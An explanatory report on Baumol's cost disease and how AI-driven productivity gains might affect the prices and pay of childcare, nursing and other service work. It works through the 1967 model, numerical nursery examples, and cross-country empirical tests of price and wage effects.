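# Baumol's cost disease and AI: will care and service work become costlier and lower-paid?

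## What is Baumol's cost disease, and what is being asked about care and service jobs?

Baumol's cost disease is a theory of why some services, such as health care, teaching and live music, keep getting more expensive compared with manufactured goods. These services need nearly as much human labour as they did decades ago, but their workers expect their pay to rise with pay elsewhere. The theory is named after the American economist William Baumol, who developed it with his colleague William Bowen in the mid-1960s and formalised it in 1967.

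If AI raises output per worker quickly in software and office work, but slowly in looking after toddlers or frail old people, then care should become more expensive relative to most other things. In Baumol's model, this happens because care workers' pay rises along with everyone else's. The model therefore doesn't support another common prediction, that care workers will earn less. If they do end up lower-paid, something else must be holding their pay down. For example, many people who have lost other jobs might move into care work, or governments that fund care might refuse to pay more for it.

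### The string quartet

The idea came from a study of theatres, orchestras and dance companies, many of which spent more than they earned. John D. Rockefeller III and the Twentieth Century Fund, a research foundation, wanted to encourage the arts in the United States and looked for an economist to examine their finances. Baumol, then at Princeton, said he was too busy, but later agreed on condition that Bowen, a young assistant professor, took part. The two gathered statistics on budgets. VoxEU's *How William Baumol created cultural economics* reprints a recollection in which Baumol woke at four one morning knowing why the costs were going up and wrote down a few notes.

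His explanation starts from the labour in a performance. Nobody had managed to cut the labour in a live 45-minute Schubert quartet much below three hours (four players for three quarters of an hour each), he and Bowen wrote in a passage that New Music USA's *New Music Economics (Part 2)* quotes. Manufacturers, meanwhile, had been cutting the labour in a typical product since the industrial revolution. As their workers' pay rises, the quartet has to pay more too, or its cellist will give up music for a better-paying job, as Chicago Booth's *Diagnosing William Baumol's Cost Disease* puts it. A car maker can offset higher wages by using less labour per car, but the quartet can't, so the whole pay rise is added to the cost of the concert. Baumol and Bowen (1966), in *Performing Arts*, concluded that the faster other industries raise their productivity, the faster the relative cost of live performance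 climbs.

Baumol used different pieces of music as his example over the years. In an interview in *Symphony Orchestra Economics*, he chose a half-hour Haydn symphony for 30 musicians, which takes 15 hours of labour to perform today, just as it did at the end of the eighteenth century. He said the labour needed to make a car, by contrast, falls by more than 3 percent a year, and a 3 percent annual fall would halve it in about 23 years.

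Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, divided economic activities by the role that labour plays in the product. People who buy an air conditioner neither know nor care how many hours of work went into it, so the manufacturer can keep reducing the hours. In other activities, such as playing in a quartet or looking after children in a nursery, the labour is "itself the end product", and buyers judge quality by how much of it they get. His clearest example was teaching, where parents object if a class grows to 50 pupils. He called activities of the first kind progressive, meaning their productivity rises steadily. The others, whose productivity rises slowly or not at all, make up what he later called the stagnant sector.

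A "stagnant" service can still become more productive, but much more slowly than other parts of the economy. *Baumol's common cold*, from the Eastman School of Music, quotes an example from Baumol's 2012 book: Mozart needed six days to get from Vienna to Frankfurt for a performance in 1790, and the same trip now takes about six hours. If travel time is counted, even a quartet has become more productive, though far less so than a car factory. The cost disease also depends on productivity growth elsewhere in the economy. Baumol (2006) observed in *The Arts in the "New Economy"* that productivity hardly rose in any activity before the industrial age, so no service could fall far behind.

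One recorded performance can now reach millions of people, which has made music much cheaper for listeners who don't need to be in the hall. New Music USA argues that recordings are not a counterexample to the cost disease, because a record company does not perform but buys a performance and sells copies. That is a fair answer for listeners who want to hear music live. Teaching is divided in a similar way. The Stanford economist Caroline Hoxby told Marketplace (2024) that some areas of education no longer have much live performance, and online classes let one professor reach thousands of students. Whether a service is stagnant therefore depends partly on what its buyers will accept as a substitute, and parents of a two-year-old will accept few substitutes for a caregiver.

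### Prices and pay in a nursery

Childcare always needs a certain number of carers per child per hour, as the economist Michael Rushton points out in *B is for Baumol & Bowen*. As an invented example, suppose that one carer looks after four toddlers and a factory worker makes two kettles an hour. Both earn $20 an hour, and wages are the only cost. An hour of childcare then costs $5 per child, and a kettle costs $10.

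Productivity is output per hour of work. In an hour, the carer provides four child-hours of care and the factory worker makes two kettles. The relative price of childcare is its price measured in something else, here half a kettle per child-hour. Real pay is what a wage can buy, and an hour's wage buys either worker two kettles or four child-hours of care. Relative pay is one group's wage as a share of another's, and the carer's is 100 percent of the factory worker's.

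Now suppose the factory worker's productivity doubles to four kettles an hour and her pay doubles to $40. A kettle still costs $10. If the nursery has to match that pay to keep its staff, the price of an hour of childcare doubles from $5 to $10 per child, the price of a kettle, and this increase is the cost disease. The carer's pay relative to the factory worker's has not changed. Her real pay has doubled if she spends it on kettles but has not risen if she spends it on childcare, because an hour's wage still buys four hours of care.

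So a service can become much more expensive relative to goods without becoming harder to afford. Baumol emphasised this later in life, and in Policy Options he credited the economist Joan Robinson with the reasoning behind it. If productivity is rising everywhere, even slowly in some places, everything takes less human labour than before, and society can have more of everything. But individuals benefit unevenly. If the price of an hour of childcare rises from $5 to $10, a parent whose wage has gone from $20 to $40 an hour still pays a quarter of an hour's wage for it, while a parent still earning $20 now pays half.

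### Three meanings of "lower-paid"

In his lecture *Health Care as a Handicraft Industry*, Baumol (1995) distinguished the level of medical costs from their growth. Malpractice suits and doctors' high earnings may help explain why American health care is expensive, but he did not think they could explain why health care has kept getting more expensive for decades in many countries. Claims about pay need the same distinction, because "care workers will be lower-paid" can mean at least three things.

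"Lower-paid" can mean that care workers earn less than other people do today. This is a claim about the level of pay, which has no bearing on the cost disease and is not explained by it. Baumol assumed equal wages in the two sectors in his 1967 paper, but only for simplicity, and he noted that the model can easily accommodate differences. If carers always earn 60 percent of what factory workers earn, the price of care rises just as it would with equal pay.

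It can also mean that care workers will fall further behind. If the nursery raises pay to $30 while the factory raises it to $40, the carer's relative pay drops from 100 to 75 percent. Childcare still becomes more expensive, at $7.50 an hour or three quarters of a kettle, and the carer is still better off, since an hour's work now buys three kettles instead of two. Baumol accepted that pay in one activity can lag, but he did not expect a disparity to last indefinitely, because workers can move between jobs in the long run. Writers on the arts have been less strict about pay keeping up. The economist Peter Albin, reviewing *Performing Arts*, thought that performers' pay had to keep up only "to some extent", and New Music USA says that it hardly keeps up at all, which it attributes to the artists' dedication. Plenty of care workers are presumably attached to their work too, and an employer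 can rely on that to hold down pay for a long time.

The harshest meaning of "lower-paid" is that care workers' wages will buy less. Suppose the nursery cuts the hourly wage to $18, so an hour's work buys fewer kettles. An hour of childcare then costs $4.50, which makes care cheaper relative to kettles, the reverse of the cost disease. As long as wages are the only cost and each carer looks after the same number of children, care cannot become more expensive relative to kettles while the carer's wage buys fewer of them.

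This is a difficulty for anyone who expects care to become both costlier and worse paid in absolute terms, though both could still happen. The extra money might go to rent, insurance, administration or the owner's profit, or new rules might require more staff per child. A carer whose rent has risen faster than her wage can also be worse off, even if her wage buys more goods such as kettles. Each of these possibilities needs its own evidence, because slow productivity growth in care doesn't show that any of them is happening.

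### Which jobs

Baumol's 1967 examples of services with slow productivity growth included schools, hospitals, social services, police patrols and restaurants. This report covers jobs in which a person looks after, teaches or serves another person, usually face to face. In the United States, registered nurses earn well above the typical wage, while home care aides and childcare workers earn well below it. The jobs also vary widely in their entry requirements and in who pays for the work.

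| Job (United States) | What it takes to start | Who mostly pays |
|---|---|---|
| Home care aides | Often little formal training | Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes) and families |
| Childcare workers | Background check and some training; rules vary by state | Parents, with public subsidies for some |
| Nursing assistants | A short state-approved course and a test | Medicaid, Medicare (public insurance mainly for older people) and families |
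| Registered nurses | A nursing qualification, a national exam and a state licence | Private insurers and government |
| Public-school teachers | Usually a degree and a state licence | State and local taxpayers |
| Hospitality and personal services | Usually nothing formal, though hairdressers need a licence | Customers |

Entry rules limit how fast workers can move into an occupation. Someone who loses an office job could become a home care aide within weeks. Becoming a nurse takes years, so nurses have some protection against a sudden rush of applicants.

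How an employer can fund a pay rise depends on who pays for the service. A restaurant can raise its prices and risk losing customers, but a home care agency that relies on Medicaid has to work within the rate the state sets, regardless of what nearby warehouses pay. The cost disease also persists when public money pays for the service. As Rushton says of childcare, a subsidy moves the rising cost from the parent to the taxpayer.

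These jobs also differ in how stagnant they are. When Chicago Booth asked a panel of economists about Baumol's theory in 2017, David Cutler of Harvard answered "uncertain" because health care has a lot of technological change. A hospital nurse works with machines, drugs and electronic records that keep improving, while an aide who helps a 90-year-old man out of bed and into the shower has seen much less technological change.

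### Augmentation and automation

AI can raise productivity outside care work in two ways, which may have opposite effects on care workers' pay. Augmentation makes workers more productive at tasks they still do, as when a program drafts a contract and a lawyer corrects it. Automation takes over tasks that workers used to do, as when a program answers calls in place of a call-centre agent.

Output per hour rises in both cases, so a productivity figure cannot be used to tell which has happened. The difference matters a great deal to the nursery carer. Her employer matched the factory's $40 because the factory would have hired her. If AI makes workers elsewhere more valuable and their employers want more of them, she keeps that bargaining power. If AI does the work instead, she may lose the outside offer, and some of the people who used to hold those jobs may apply for hers. Whether AI helps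 workers or replaces them does not fully determine the outcome, though. If lawyers draft contracts twice as fast but clients do not want many more contracts, there could end up being fewer lawyers.

Most economists accept the basic theory, although Gray (2018) reports in *Baumol's Cost Disease* that some still doubt it. In the Chicago Booth poll, 59 percent of the panel agreed that rising productivity in manufacturing makes labour-intensive services such as education and health care cost more, or 88 percent when the pollsters weighted answers by confidence. William Nordhaus of Yale was one of the few who disagreed. He wrote that the effect "could go either way depending upon labor demand," which bears directly on AI.

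## What does Baumol's 1967 model predict for costs and for pay?

Nordhaus's reservation concerns Baumol's assumption about wages. Baumol described his 1967 model, which takes up about two pages of algebra, as "rudimentary". It yields a firm prediction about the cost of services, but it assumes that the people who provide them earn the same as other workers, so it can't be used to predict whether care workers' pay will keep up.

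### One premise and three assumptions

Baumol wrote that his only "really essential" assumption was that technology puts each economic activity into either the progressive or the stagnant group. He argued that an activity's group depends on the role labour plays in it, so activities with slow productivity growth today should still have slow growth decades from now. In his 1995 lecture, he added that the industries with slow productivity growth a century earlier were by and large still the slow ones, and he counted legal services among them. Software now drafts contracts, so the grouping may prove less permanent than he thought.

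He then made three more assumptions. First, labour is the only cost, which he admitted was "patently unrealistic" but keeps the mathematics simple. Second, wages in the two sectors rise and fall together. Third, money wages rise as fast as productivity in the progressive sector, because unions notice when their members produce more and ask for a matching pay rise.

The assumption about money wages matters least. In the kettle example, as in Baumol's model, the factory worker's pay doubled with her output and a kettle still cost $10. Her pay might instead have stayed at $20 while competition pushed the price of a kettle down to $5. Standard competitive theory predicts the second outcome, as Lewis, Peng and Ryner (2017) explain in *Welfare Capitalism in Post-Industrial Times*. Either way, if the nursery pays the same wage as the factory, the price of an hour of childcare rises from half a kettle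 to a whole one, and only the general level of prices differs.

Baumol wrote that only his premise about technology was essential, but he also called the link between wages "far more important" than the assumption that labour is the only cost. He assumed that wages move together because labour is mobile, which is a claim about labour markets and doesn't follow from anything about productivity. Economists still find this assumption a convenient simplification. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), which models how automation affects the cost of public services, has a single wage for public and private employers.

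### Why the relative cost rises

Call the stagnant sector 1 and the progressive sector 2. Baumol wrote their outputs as:

Y₁ = aL₁

Y₂ = bL₂eʳᵗ

Here L₁ and L₂ are the hours of labour in each sector, and a and b are constants. The term eʳᵗ represents growth at a steady compound rate r over t years. In the nursery, output per hour of work stays at a, which is four child-hours. In the kettle factory, it starts at b, which is two kettles. Both sectors pay the same hourly wage, W = W₀eʳᵗ, which grows with productivity in the progressive sector.

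The cost of one unit of output is the wage bill divided by output. For the stagnant service, this is WL₁/Y₁, or W₀eʳᵗ/a. For the progressive product, it is WL₂/Y₂, which simplifies to W₀/b because the growth terms cancel. Baumol's first proposition follows that the unit cost of the stagnant service rises without limit, while that of the progressive product stays constant. If wages and progressive-sector productivity both grow by 2 percent a year, the service's unit cost also rises by 2 percent a year and doubles in about 35 years.

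Dividing one cost by the other gives (b/a)eʳᵗ. The wage cancels, so relative cost grows at the rate r even if wages don't follow productivity, as Baumol pointed out. But it cancels only because both sectors pay the same wage.

Baumol noted that progress elsewhere would not make stagnant services more expensive if their labour markets could be "sealed off" and their wages held constant, but he thought this very unlikely. Care workers would in effect be sealed off if they had no better job to move to, and automation could bring them closer to that situation.

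### What happens to output, jobs and growth

His second proposition concerns what people buy as the service becomes more expensive. If households always divide their spending between the two sectors in the same proportions, labour must also divide in constant proportions, because wages are the only cost. L₁/L₂ therefore equals a constant A, and the ratio of outputs, Y₁/Y₂, is aA/(beʳᵗ), which shrinks towards zero. Baumol concluded that stagnant services tend to decline, and perhaps vanish, unless demand for them is highly inelastic, meaning that buyers hardly react to price. His examples included stately homes, haute cuisine and hand-worked furniture, and he expected amateurs to take over some of this work.

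In the case Baumol worked through, the service "declines" only relative to the growing output of goods. The amount provided and the hours people spend providing it do not fall. Care jobs would disappear in the model only if households devoted a shrinking share of their spending to care.

The third proposition describes a society that wants care to keep pace with goods. That might happen because government subsidises it, because buyers are insensitive to its price, or because people want much more of it as they get richer. Keeping Y₁/Y₂ constant requires L₁/L₂ to grow in line with productivity in the progressive sector. If K is the starting ratio of L₁ to L₂ and L is the total labour force, then:

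L₁ = L × Keʳᵗ/(1 + Keʳᵗ)

Over time, the number of workers in the stagnant sector approaches L, the total workforce. For example, if half of all workers start there and productivity in the other sector doubles every ten years, the stagnant sector employs two thirds of workers after ten years, four fifths after 20 and eight ninths after 30.

The fourth proposition is that this movement of workers slows growth. If the two outputs keep the same ratio, total output grows at the rate r/(1 + Keʳᵗ), which is r multiplied by the share of labour still in the progressive sector. In the example, growth starts at about 3.5 percent a year and falls to 2.3 percent after ten years and 1.4 percent after 20. It approaches zero if the labour force isn't growing.

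The economist Nicholas Oulton objected to this last result in 2001. Many slow-growing services, such as accounting and cleaning, are inputs that manufacturers buy. Even small productivity gains in those services make manufacturing more efficient, so a shift of labour towards them need not slow the whole economy. *Revisiting Baumol's Disease* accepts this logic but reports that the benefit did not appear in six large economies, because total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital together) fell in their business services. Oulton suspects that the figures are wrong. AI might also reverse the trend, since much business service work consists of writing, calculating and programming. But his objection has little bearing on nurseries and care homes, which sell to families rather than manufacturers, and it does not affect the result about relative costs.

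### When care pay and other pay differ

In all four propositions, a care worker earns the same as everyone else. Baumol relaxed this assumption in the 1995 lecture, using an example adapted from his book with Bowen. In the example, car workers' productivity and pay both rise by 4 percent a year, so the labour cost of a car doesn't change. Musicians' pay rises by 2 percent a year and their productivity doesn't rise at all, so a performance costs 2 percent more each year. Live music still becomes more expensive relative to cars, but half as fast as it would if musicians' pay also rose by 4 percent.

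The same reasoning works for any pair of wages. If wages are the only cost and competition keeps prices equal to costs, the price of care is the care wage divided by care output per hour. The price of market goods, meaning everything that the progressive sector sells, is the market wage divided by market output per hour. Dividing one by the other gives:

relative price of care = (care wage ÷ market wage) × (market output per hour ÷ care output per hour)

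The growth rate of care's relative price equals the growth rate of care workers' relative pay plus the productivity gap, which is productivity growth in the market sector minus productivity growth in care. In the music example, relative pay falls by about 2 percent a year and the gap is 4 percent, so the relative price rises by about 2 percent.

Baumol's 1967 result is the special case in which care workers' relative pay doesn't change and the relative price of care grows as fast as the productivity gap. If care workers' labour market were sealed off from the rest, which Baumol thought very unlikely, their relative pay would fall as fast as the gap widened, and the relative price of care wouldn't change. The productivity gap alone therefore doesn't determine whether care pay will keep up, lag or collapse, and the price of care will adjust to whichever happens.

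The political scientists Iversen and Wren (1998) argued in *Equality, Employment, and Budgetary Restraint* that if pay in services closely follows pay in manufacturing, private services become expensive and create few new jobs. If a country lets pay at the bottom fall, services get cheaper, people buy more of them, and employment grows. Alternatively, government can hire the workers itself at relatively good pay and cover the cost through taxes or borrowing. Iversen and Wren concluded that a country can have only two of three things: fairly equal pay, high employment and a restrained public budget.

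Lewis and colleagues trace this conclusion to a change in Baumol's assumption about linked wages. As they read Iversen and Wren, a sector's potential for productivity growth limits what it can pay. Lewis and colleagues reject that limit, arguing that a sector's economic performance depends at least as much on its power over prices. An employer protected from competition can charge more without raising output per hour, and may share the extra revenue with its workers. The two papers disagree about how much room governments have, but in both, service pay depends partly on institutions and political choices.

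The nursery example also suggested that care can't become dearer relative to goods while a carer's wage buys fewer of them. An equation shows why, provided that labour is the only cost of care, its productivity is constant and its price just covers its cost:

price of care in market goods = care wage in market goods ÷ a

This price can rise only if the carer's wage buys more kettles, but she may still fall far behind workers in other jobs if their wages grow much faster.

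The link between the price of care and the carer's own wage doesn't depend on how wages and prices are set in the rest of the economy. The relative-price formula above, however, assumes that market firms charge no more than their labour costs, which would be wrong if technology companies kept much of the gain from AI as profit.

### Three paths over ten years

Suppose AI doubles market productivity in ten years, growth of about 7.2 percent a year. Market pay also doubles, from $20 an hour to $40, and the price of a kettle stays at $10. A carer still looks after four children, and parents pay only for her time. The table shows three paths for care pay.

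| | At the start | Care pay doubles | Care pay rises 40% | Care pay falls 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carer's hourly pay | $20 | $40 | $28 | $18 |
| Price of one child-hour | $5 | $10 | $7 | $4.50 |
| Care pay as a share of market pay | 100% | 100% | 70% | 45% |
| Kettles that an hour's care pay buys | 2 | 4 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Child-hours that an hour's market pay buys | 4 | 4 | 5.7 | 8.9 |

Suppose other workers' pay doubles. If care pay also doubles, the price of care doubles, as Baumol predicted. If care pay rises by only 40 percent, care becomes 40 percent more expensive and carers' pay falls to 70 percent of what others earn. Care would then be both "costlier and lower-paid", if "lower-paid" means relative to other workers. Such a lag in pay is plausible. In the United States, stagnant sectors' share of employment rose from 47 to 61 percent between 1990 and 2016, while their share of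 wages fell from 57 to 56 percent, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Market Power, Low Productivity, and Lagging Wages*.

If care pay falls by 10 percent, care gets 10 percent cheaper, so there is no cost disease. Market productivity doubles in this example, so the carer's relative pay has fallen by more than half. Care gets more expensive relative to market goods only if carers keep more than 50 percent of their original relative pay. If market productivity quadrupled instead, the threshold would be 25 percent. Rapid progress in AI would therefore allow carers' relative pay to fall further while care still got more expensive.

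The bottom row of the table covers parents who work in the market sector. When care pay rises by 40 percent, childcare costs them more kettles, but they work fewer minutes to pay for it, because an hour of their pay now buys 5.7 child-hours instead of four. They save only because the carer's pay has fallen relative to theirs. If it had kept up, an hour of their pay would still buy four child-hours.

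### How care can get dearer while carers get poorer

The American Interest's *Notes on Cost Disease* (2017) applied much the same logic to American schools, colleges, health care, housing and infrastructure. Baumol's theory implies that workers' incomes in these areas should rise. According to the article, they were not rising, so something else had to explain the higher costs. The possible explanations are failures of the conditions behind the labour-only result, which are that labour is the only cost, productivity is constant, and the price just covers cost.

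Care can become more expensive even when pay falls if each worker looks after fewer clients. Suppose the carer's pay has fallen to $18 an hour and a new rule allows her to look after only three toddlers instead of four. Each child-hour then costs $6, which is 20 percent more than the original $5, even though her pay is 10 percent lower. In Baumol's terms, her productivity has fallen. Parents may well think the extra attention is worth the money, but if output is measured only in child-hours, the service has become more expensive.

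Rent and insurance can have the same effect. If a nursery charges $7.50 per child-hour, with $5 going to wages and $2.50 to rent and insurance, a 10 percent fall in wages and a doubling of the other costs would raise the price to $9.50. Profit can also have this effect, since the owner of the only nursery in a district might be able to cut pay and raise fees in the same year.

Equipment can raise costs or hold them down. A care home that buys hoists and monitors has to recover their cost from its residents. If equipment keeps getting cheaper, it holds down the total cost for a while, but Baumol explained that this effect fades as equipment becomes a smaller share of the total. In television, transmission became so cheap that performers took up a growing share of broadcasters' budgets, and the cost of broadcasting eventually rose about as fast as the cost of live performance.

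According to Baumol, the price of an American doctor's services more than doubled between 1948 and 1992 after adjusting for inflation, but doctors' median net income fell somewhat in real terms between 1975 and 1988. The two periods don't match, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, if doctors' real income was flat while their real prices were rising, their own pay can't have caused the increase. Other costs, such as their staff's wages, presumably did.

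### Can a richer society afford dearer care?

In 1967 Baumol was gloomy about the consequences. He was writing about the finances of large cities, which spend mostly on stagnant services. He expected their budgets to keep rising whoever was mayor, and he thought the cities would need federal money. He later became much more optimistic. He recalled in Policy Options that he had agreed with Joan Robinson's note about the falling labour cost of everything but hadn't at first understood its full implications.

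Baumol's equations already contain the optimistic argument. The common wage divided by the cost of care is a, which never changes, while the wage divided by the cost of goods is beʳᵗ, which keeps growing. A worker who buys as much care as before therefore has more and more left over for other things, and can spend some of it on extra care.

In the 1995 lecture, Baumol credited a version of this argument to the economist David Bradford. Even as some workers move from making goods to providing services, the output of goods can rise because the remaining workers produce so much more. Baumol compared services to the steering wheel of a car. If steering wheels became more expensive every year but the price of the rest of the car fell faster, nobody would conclude that cars were becoming unaffordable.

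To illustrate how large the shift in spending might be, rather than to forecast it, Baumol extended the price trends of the time from 1990 to 2040, assuming that health care and education each kept the same share of real output. In this projection, health care rose from 12 percent of national spending to more than 35 percent, and education from under 7 percent to nearly 30 percent. He calculated that output of every good and service could still rise to more than 3.5 times its 1990 level. His assumed growth of 2 percent a year for 50 years would give only about 2.7 times, but his argument still holds.

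In a later calculation in Policy Options, health care rises from 15 percent of the average person's income in 2005 to 62 percent in 2105. That would leave 38 cents of each dollar for everything else, down from 85 cents. To buy the same amount of everything else, people would need incomes about 2.2 times as high, measured in those other goods, which takes growth of roughly 0.8 percent a year for a century. So the argument depends on continued growth, though not on very fast growth. Baumol accepted that condition, writing that if productivity stopped rising everywhere, the cost disease would end but poverty would be far worse.

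A country that can afford more care may still choose not to buy it. The Incidental Economist's *The Cost Disease*, a commentary on Baumol's 2012 book, points out that the outcome depends on how fast other things get cheaper and how much more of them people want. Food took a shrinking share of American household budgets over the past century, which freed money for health care. If people would rather spend the savings on bigger houses, care may be cut back. Baumol worried more about governments, because he thought politicians who wrongly believed that health care and education had become unaffordable would let both deteriorate.

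The argument is about society as a whole, which is a weakness. In the 1967 model everyone earns the same wage, so if the average worker can afford a service, every worker can. But real incomes have grown unevenly since the 1980s, and Hartwig and Krämer (2022) argue in *Baumol's Cost Disease in Times of Rising Income Inequality* that people on lower incomes may increasingly be unable to pay for vital services. Baumol also wrote that the poor suffer most, in a passage of his 2012 book that *Revisiting Baumol's Disease* quotes.

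AI could make this problem worse if most of the gains went to the owners of software and data centres and little went to wages. The country could afford more expensive care, but many families who need it could not, unless taxes or insurance moved the money to them. Carers with young children of their own would be among the most exposed. On all three paths in the table, an hour of the carer's pay buys the same four child-hours as at the start, and it would buy fewer if the nursery's rent or insurance rose faster than her wage.

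## Did prices and pay in labour-intensive services follow the model before AI?

Under Baumol's model, prices should rise fastest in industries whose productivity grows slowly, and pay in those industries should rise about as fast as pay elsewhere. William Nordhaus, one of the few dissenters in the 2017 Chicago Booth poll, had tested both predictions a decade earlier, and other economists have since repeated his test for other countries and later years.

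### Sixty-seven American industries

Nordhaus (2006), in *Baumol's Diseases* (published in a journal in 2008), used data from 1948 to 2001 on the American economy, divided into 67 industries. He repeated each test on 14 broad groups and on the 28 industries whose output he considered relatively well measured, most of them in manufacturing. To keep booms and slumps from distorting the results, he averaged growth over long periods that began and ended at turning points in the business cycle. Hartwig (2010), in *'Baumol's Diseases'*, describes Nordhaus's method and many of his estimates, and repeats the exercise for Switzerland.

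Nordhaus applied one equation to several outcomes:

growth of the outcome = γ × growth of the industry's productivity + industry effect + period effect + error

The outcome can be the industry's price, real output, employment or wage. The industry effect controls for permanent differences between industries, and the period effect controls for anything that affects all industries at once, such as general inflation. γ then measures how much faster the outcome grows when the industry's own productivity grows one percentage point faster.

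Under Baumol's theory, prices must rise more slowly in industries where productivity grows faster. In the simplest version of the model, each extra percentage point of productivity growth lowers price growth by one point. Nordhaus's estimates of this effect averaged slightly less than one point. If productivity rose by 3 percent a year in one industry and 1 percent in another, the first industry's price fell relative to the second's by nearly 2 percent a year. Nordhaus concluded that consumers capture "virtually all the gains from technological change".

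He also tested what he called factor rewards, which for workers means whether productivity growth in their own industry raised their wages. Under Baumol's assumption of a common wage, pay in an industry depends on the wider labour market and very little on the industry's own productivity, so γ should be close to zero. A strong link would have the same effect as sealing off the labour market for care, and childcare would hardly become more expensive relative to kettles.

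Nordhaus's estimates of γ for wages averaged about 0.04, meaning that a 1 percent rise in an industry's relative productivity went with a rise of about 0.04 percent in its relative pay. If productivity grows two percentage points a year faster in one industry than in another for 50 years, the ratio of the faster industry's output per hour to the slower one's rises to about 2.7 times its starting level. At Nordhaus's average estimate, the faster industry's relative pay rises by only about 4 percent.

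The price and wage estimates are also consistent with each other. The relative-price formula implies that γ for prices should equal γ for wages minus 1, or −0.96, which is close to the value Nordhaus estimated for prices.

His results for output and employment fit Baumol's model less closely. For each extra point of productivity growth, an industry's real output grew about 0.7 points faster and its employment about 0.3 points slower. Baumol's second proposition, in which households keep their spending shares constant, implies figures of 1 and 0. The third, in which the real output of services keeps pace with that of goods, implies 0 and −1. The US figures fall between the two, closer to the second proposition. Workers did move towards stagnant industries, but far more slowly than the third proposition implies.

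### Other countries and later years

In Hartwig's data on 42 Swiss industries from 1991 to 2007, health and social work roughly fit Baumol's model. Its productivity grew by only 0.1 percent a year, while its prices rose by 1.5 percent. In manufacturing, productivity grew by 2.9 percent a year and prices by 0.5 percent. Across all industries, though, the effect of productivity growth on prices was much weaker than in the United States, at about −0.2.

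Swiss wages hardly responded to an industry's productivity either, so most of the gain went to neither customers nor workers. In banking, for instance, productivity rose by 3.8 percent a year, but prices still rose by 3.5 percent a year. Hartwig suspects that business owners took most of the benefit, although he is puzzled that wages' share of Swiss national income rose over the same period.

Japan is closer to the American pattern on prices and less clear on wages. *Further insights into 'Baumol's disease' in Japan* (Hartwig, 2019) examined 46 industries between 1973 and 2005 and found a strong price effect. Most of the wage estimates were small and statistically insignificant, but two, both for broad industry groups, were above 0.3. Hartwig had found much the same in the European Union. He called the wage test inconclusive, but a γ of 0.3 would open a pay gap of about 35 percent in the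 50-year example, instead of 4 percent.

The table gives the average estimates. Each is the change, in percentage points a year, that goes with one extra point of productivity growth.

| Country and period | Effect on price growth | Effect on wage growth |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1948–2001 | nearly −1 | 0.04 |
| Switzerland, 1991–2007 | −0.16 to −0.20 | 0.01 to 0.02 |
| Japan, 1973–2005 | −0.63 to −0.66 | about 0.12 |

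Rial Quiroga, an economist at the Complutense University of Madrid, repeated the test on American data for 1999 to 2018. He also regrouped the figures so that each final product includes the work of its suppliers. A hospital's productivity, for example, includes that of the laundry and the software firm it pays. In both versions, prices rose faster where productivity grew more slowly, as Baumol predicted, but the effect was significantly smaller than the one Nordhaus found for earlier decades. He found no robust evidence in either version that an industry's productivity raises its wages.

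Hartwig attributed a similar shortfall in his European results to using a different database from Nordhaus. That can't explain Rial Quiroga's shortfall, because he used figures from the same American agency as Nordhaus. He thinks industries with fast productivity growth no longer pass all of the gains on to customers. If technology companies did the same with AI, care would still become more expensive relative to their products, but by less than the productivity gap implies.

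### The difficulty of measuring care

All these results depend on productivity figures, which are least reliable for services. Statisticians know roughly what a nursing home earns and how many hours its staff work, but they have to decide how much of any revenue growth comes from higher prices and how much from more or better care. If they miss an improvement in care, such as better fall prevention, they overstate inflation and understate output.

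Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi (2022), in *Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease*, give the example of expensive restaurants, which use more staff per meal, gradually replacing cheap ones. If statisticians count the extra staff but not the better food, measured productivity falls even though no restaurant has become less efficient.

Errors of this kind bias the results in Baumol's favour. Overstating a price rise means understating productivity growth, so the two would move in opposite directions in the data even if his theory were false. Random errors in productivity also push its estimated link with wages towards zero, as his theory predicts. In Japan, price effects in the well-measured industries ranged from −0.67 to −0.85, on the whole at least as strong as those for all industries, so measurement error is unlikely to explain the whole result.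 However, those industries include hardly any care work.

Duernecker and colleagues list labour productivity growth for 37 American service industries between 1947 and 2019. They weight hours by workers' skill, so the figures differ somewhat from plain output per hour.

| Industry | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Broadcasting and telecommunications | 4.74% |
| Social assistance, which includes childcare | 2.32% |
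| Retail trade | 2.12% |
| Doctors' offices, clinics and home health care | 0.69% |
| Educational services | 0.65% |
| Hospitals, nursing homes and residential care | 0.11% |
| State and local government | −0.01% |
| Restaurants and bars | −0.50% |

Most care industries are near the bottom for productivity growth, as Baumol would have expected. The exception is social assistance, where output per skill-weighted hour would have risen about fivefold at the measured rate of 2.32 percent a year for 72 years. That is very hard to believe of nurseries, where a carer can look after only so many toddlers. The mix of services in the category may have changed, or statisticians may have underestimated how much prices rose. Nursery staffing is better evidence about childcare than the official productivity series, under which childcare would count as a progressive industry.

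### Was the disease cured around 2000?

In 2003 the economists Jack Triplett and Barry Bosworth announced that Baumol's disease had been "cured". Productivity growth in American services had risen after 1995, partly because of information technology, to roughly the rate in the rest of the economy.

Their claim concerned services as a whole, which include telephone companies, wholesalers and stockbrokers as well as nursing homes. Baumol himself had accepted by 1985 that services include some of the economy's most progressive activities alongside the most stagnant. Faster growth in telecommunications raises the average for services, but it doesn't help a nursing home wash its residents faster, and may even make the home relatively more expensive. Duernecker and colleagues also find that productivity growth in progressive services slowed, mostly after 2000. In Rial Quiroga's data, which begin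 in 1999, prices in stagnant industries still rose faster than average, although the cure should have been working by then.

The episode raises a doubt about Baumol's premise that an activity stays progressive or stagnant more or less for good. Duernecker and colleagues compared 37 service industries before and after 1983 and found that 22 stayed in the same group, 11 went from progressive to stagnant, and only four went from stagnant to progressive. The industries that switched were fairly small, together accounting for about a fifth of the service sector's value added (revenue minus the cost of bought-in materials and services). The grouping was therefore mostly stable, but an industry could leave the stagnant group within a few decades.

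Duernecker and colleagues use "cost disease" differently, to mean the slowdown in growth that Baumol's fourth proposition describes. They estimate that between 1949 and 2019 the shift toward industries with slow productivity growth cut American labour productivity growth by 0.16 percentage points a year and total factor productivity growth by 0.24 points. Without it, total factor productivity would have been 18 percent higher by 2019. They expect the future slowdown to be milder because much of the past effect came from the move out of goods production, which has already shrunk to about a fifth of the economy. The future effect will depend mostly on how people divide their spending among services.

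In their model, people want proportionally more stagnant services as they get richer, but they also treat progressive services as substitutes for them. If productivity in stagnant services grows too slowly, the widening price gap eventually outweighs the effect of higher incomes, and the share of spending on stagnant services shrinks towards zero.

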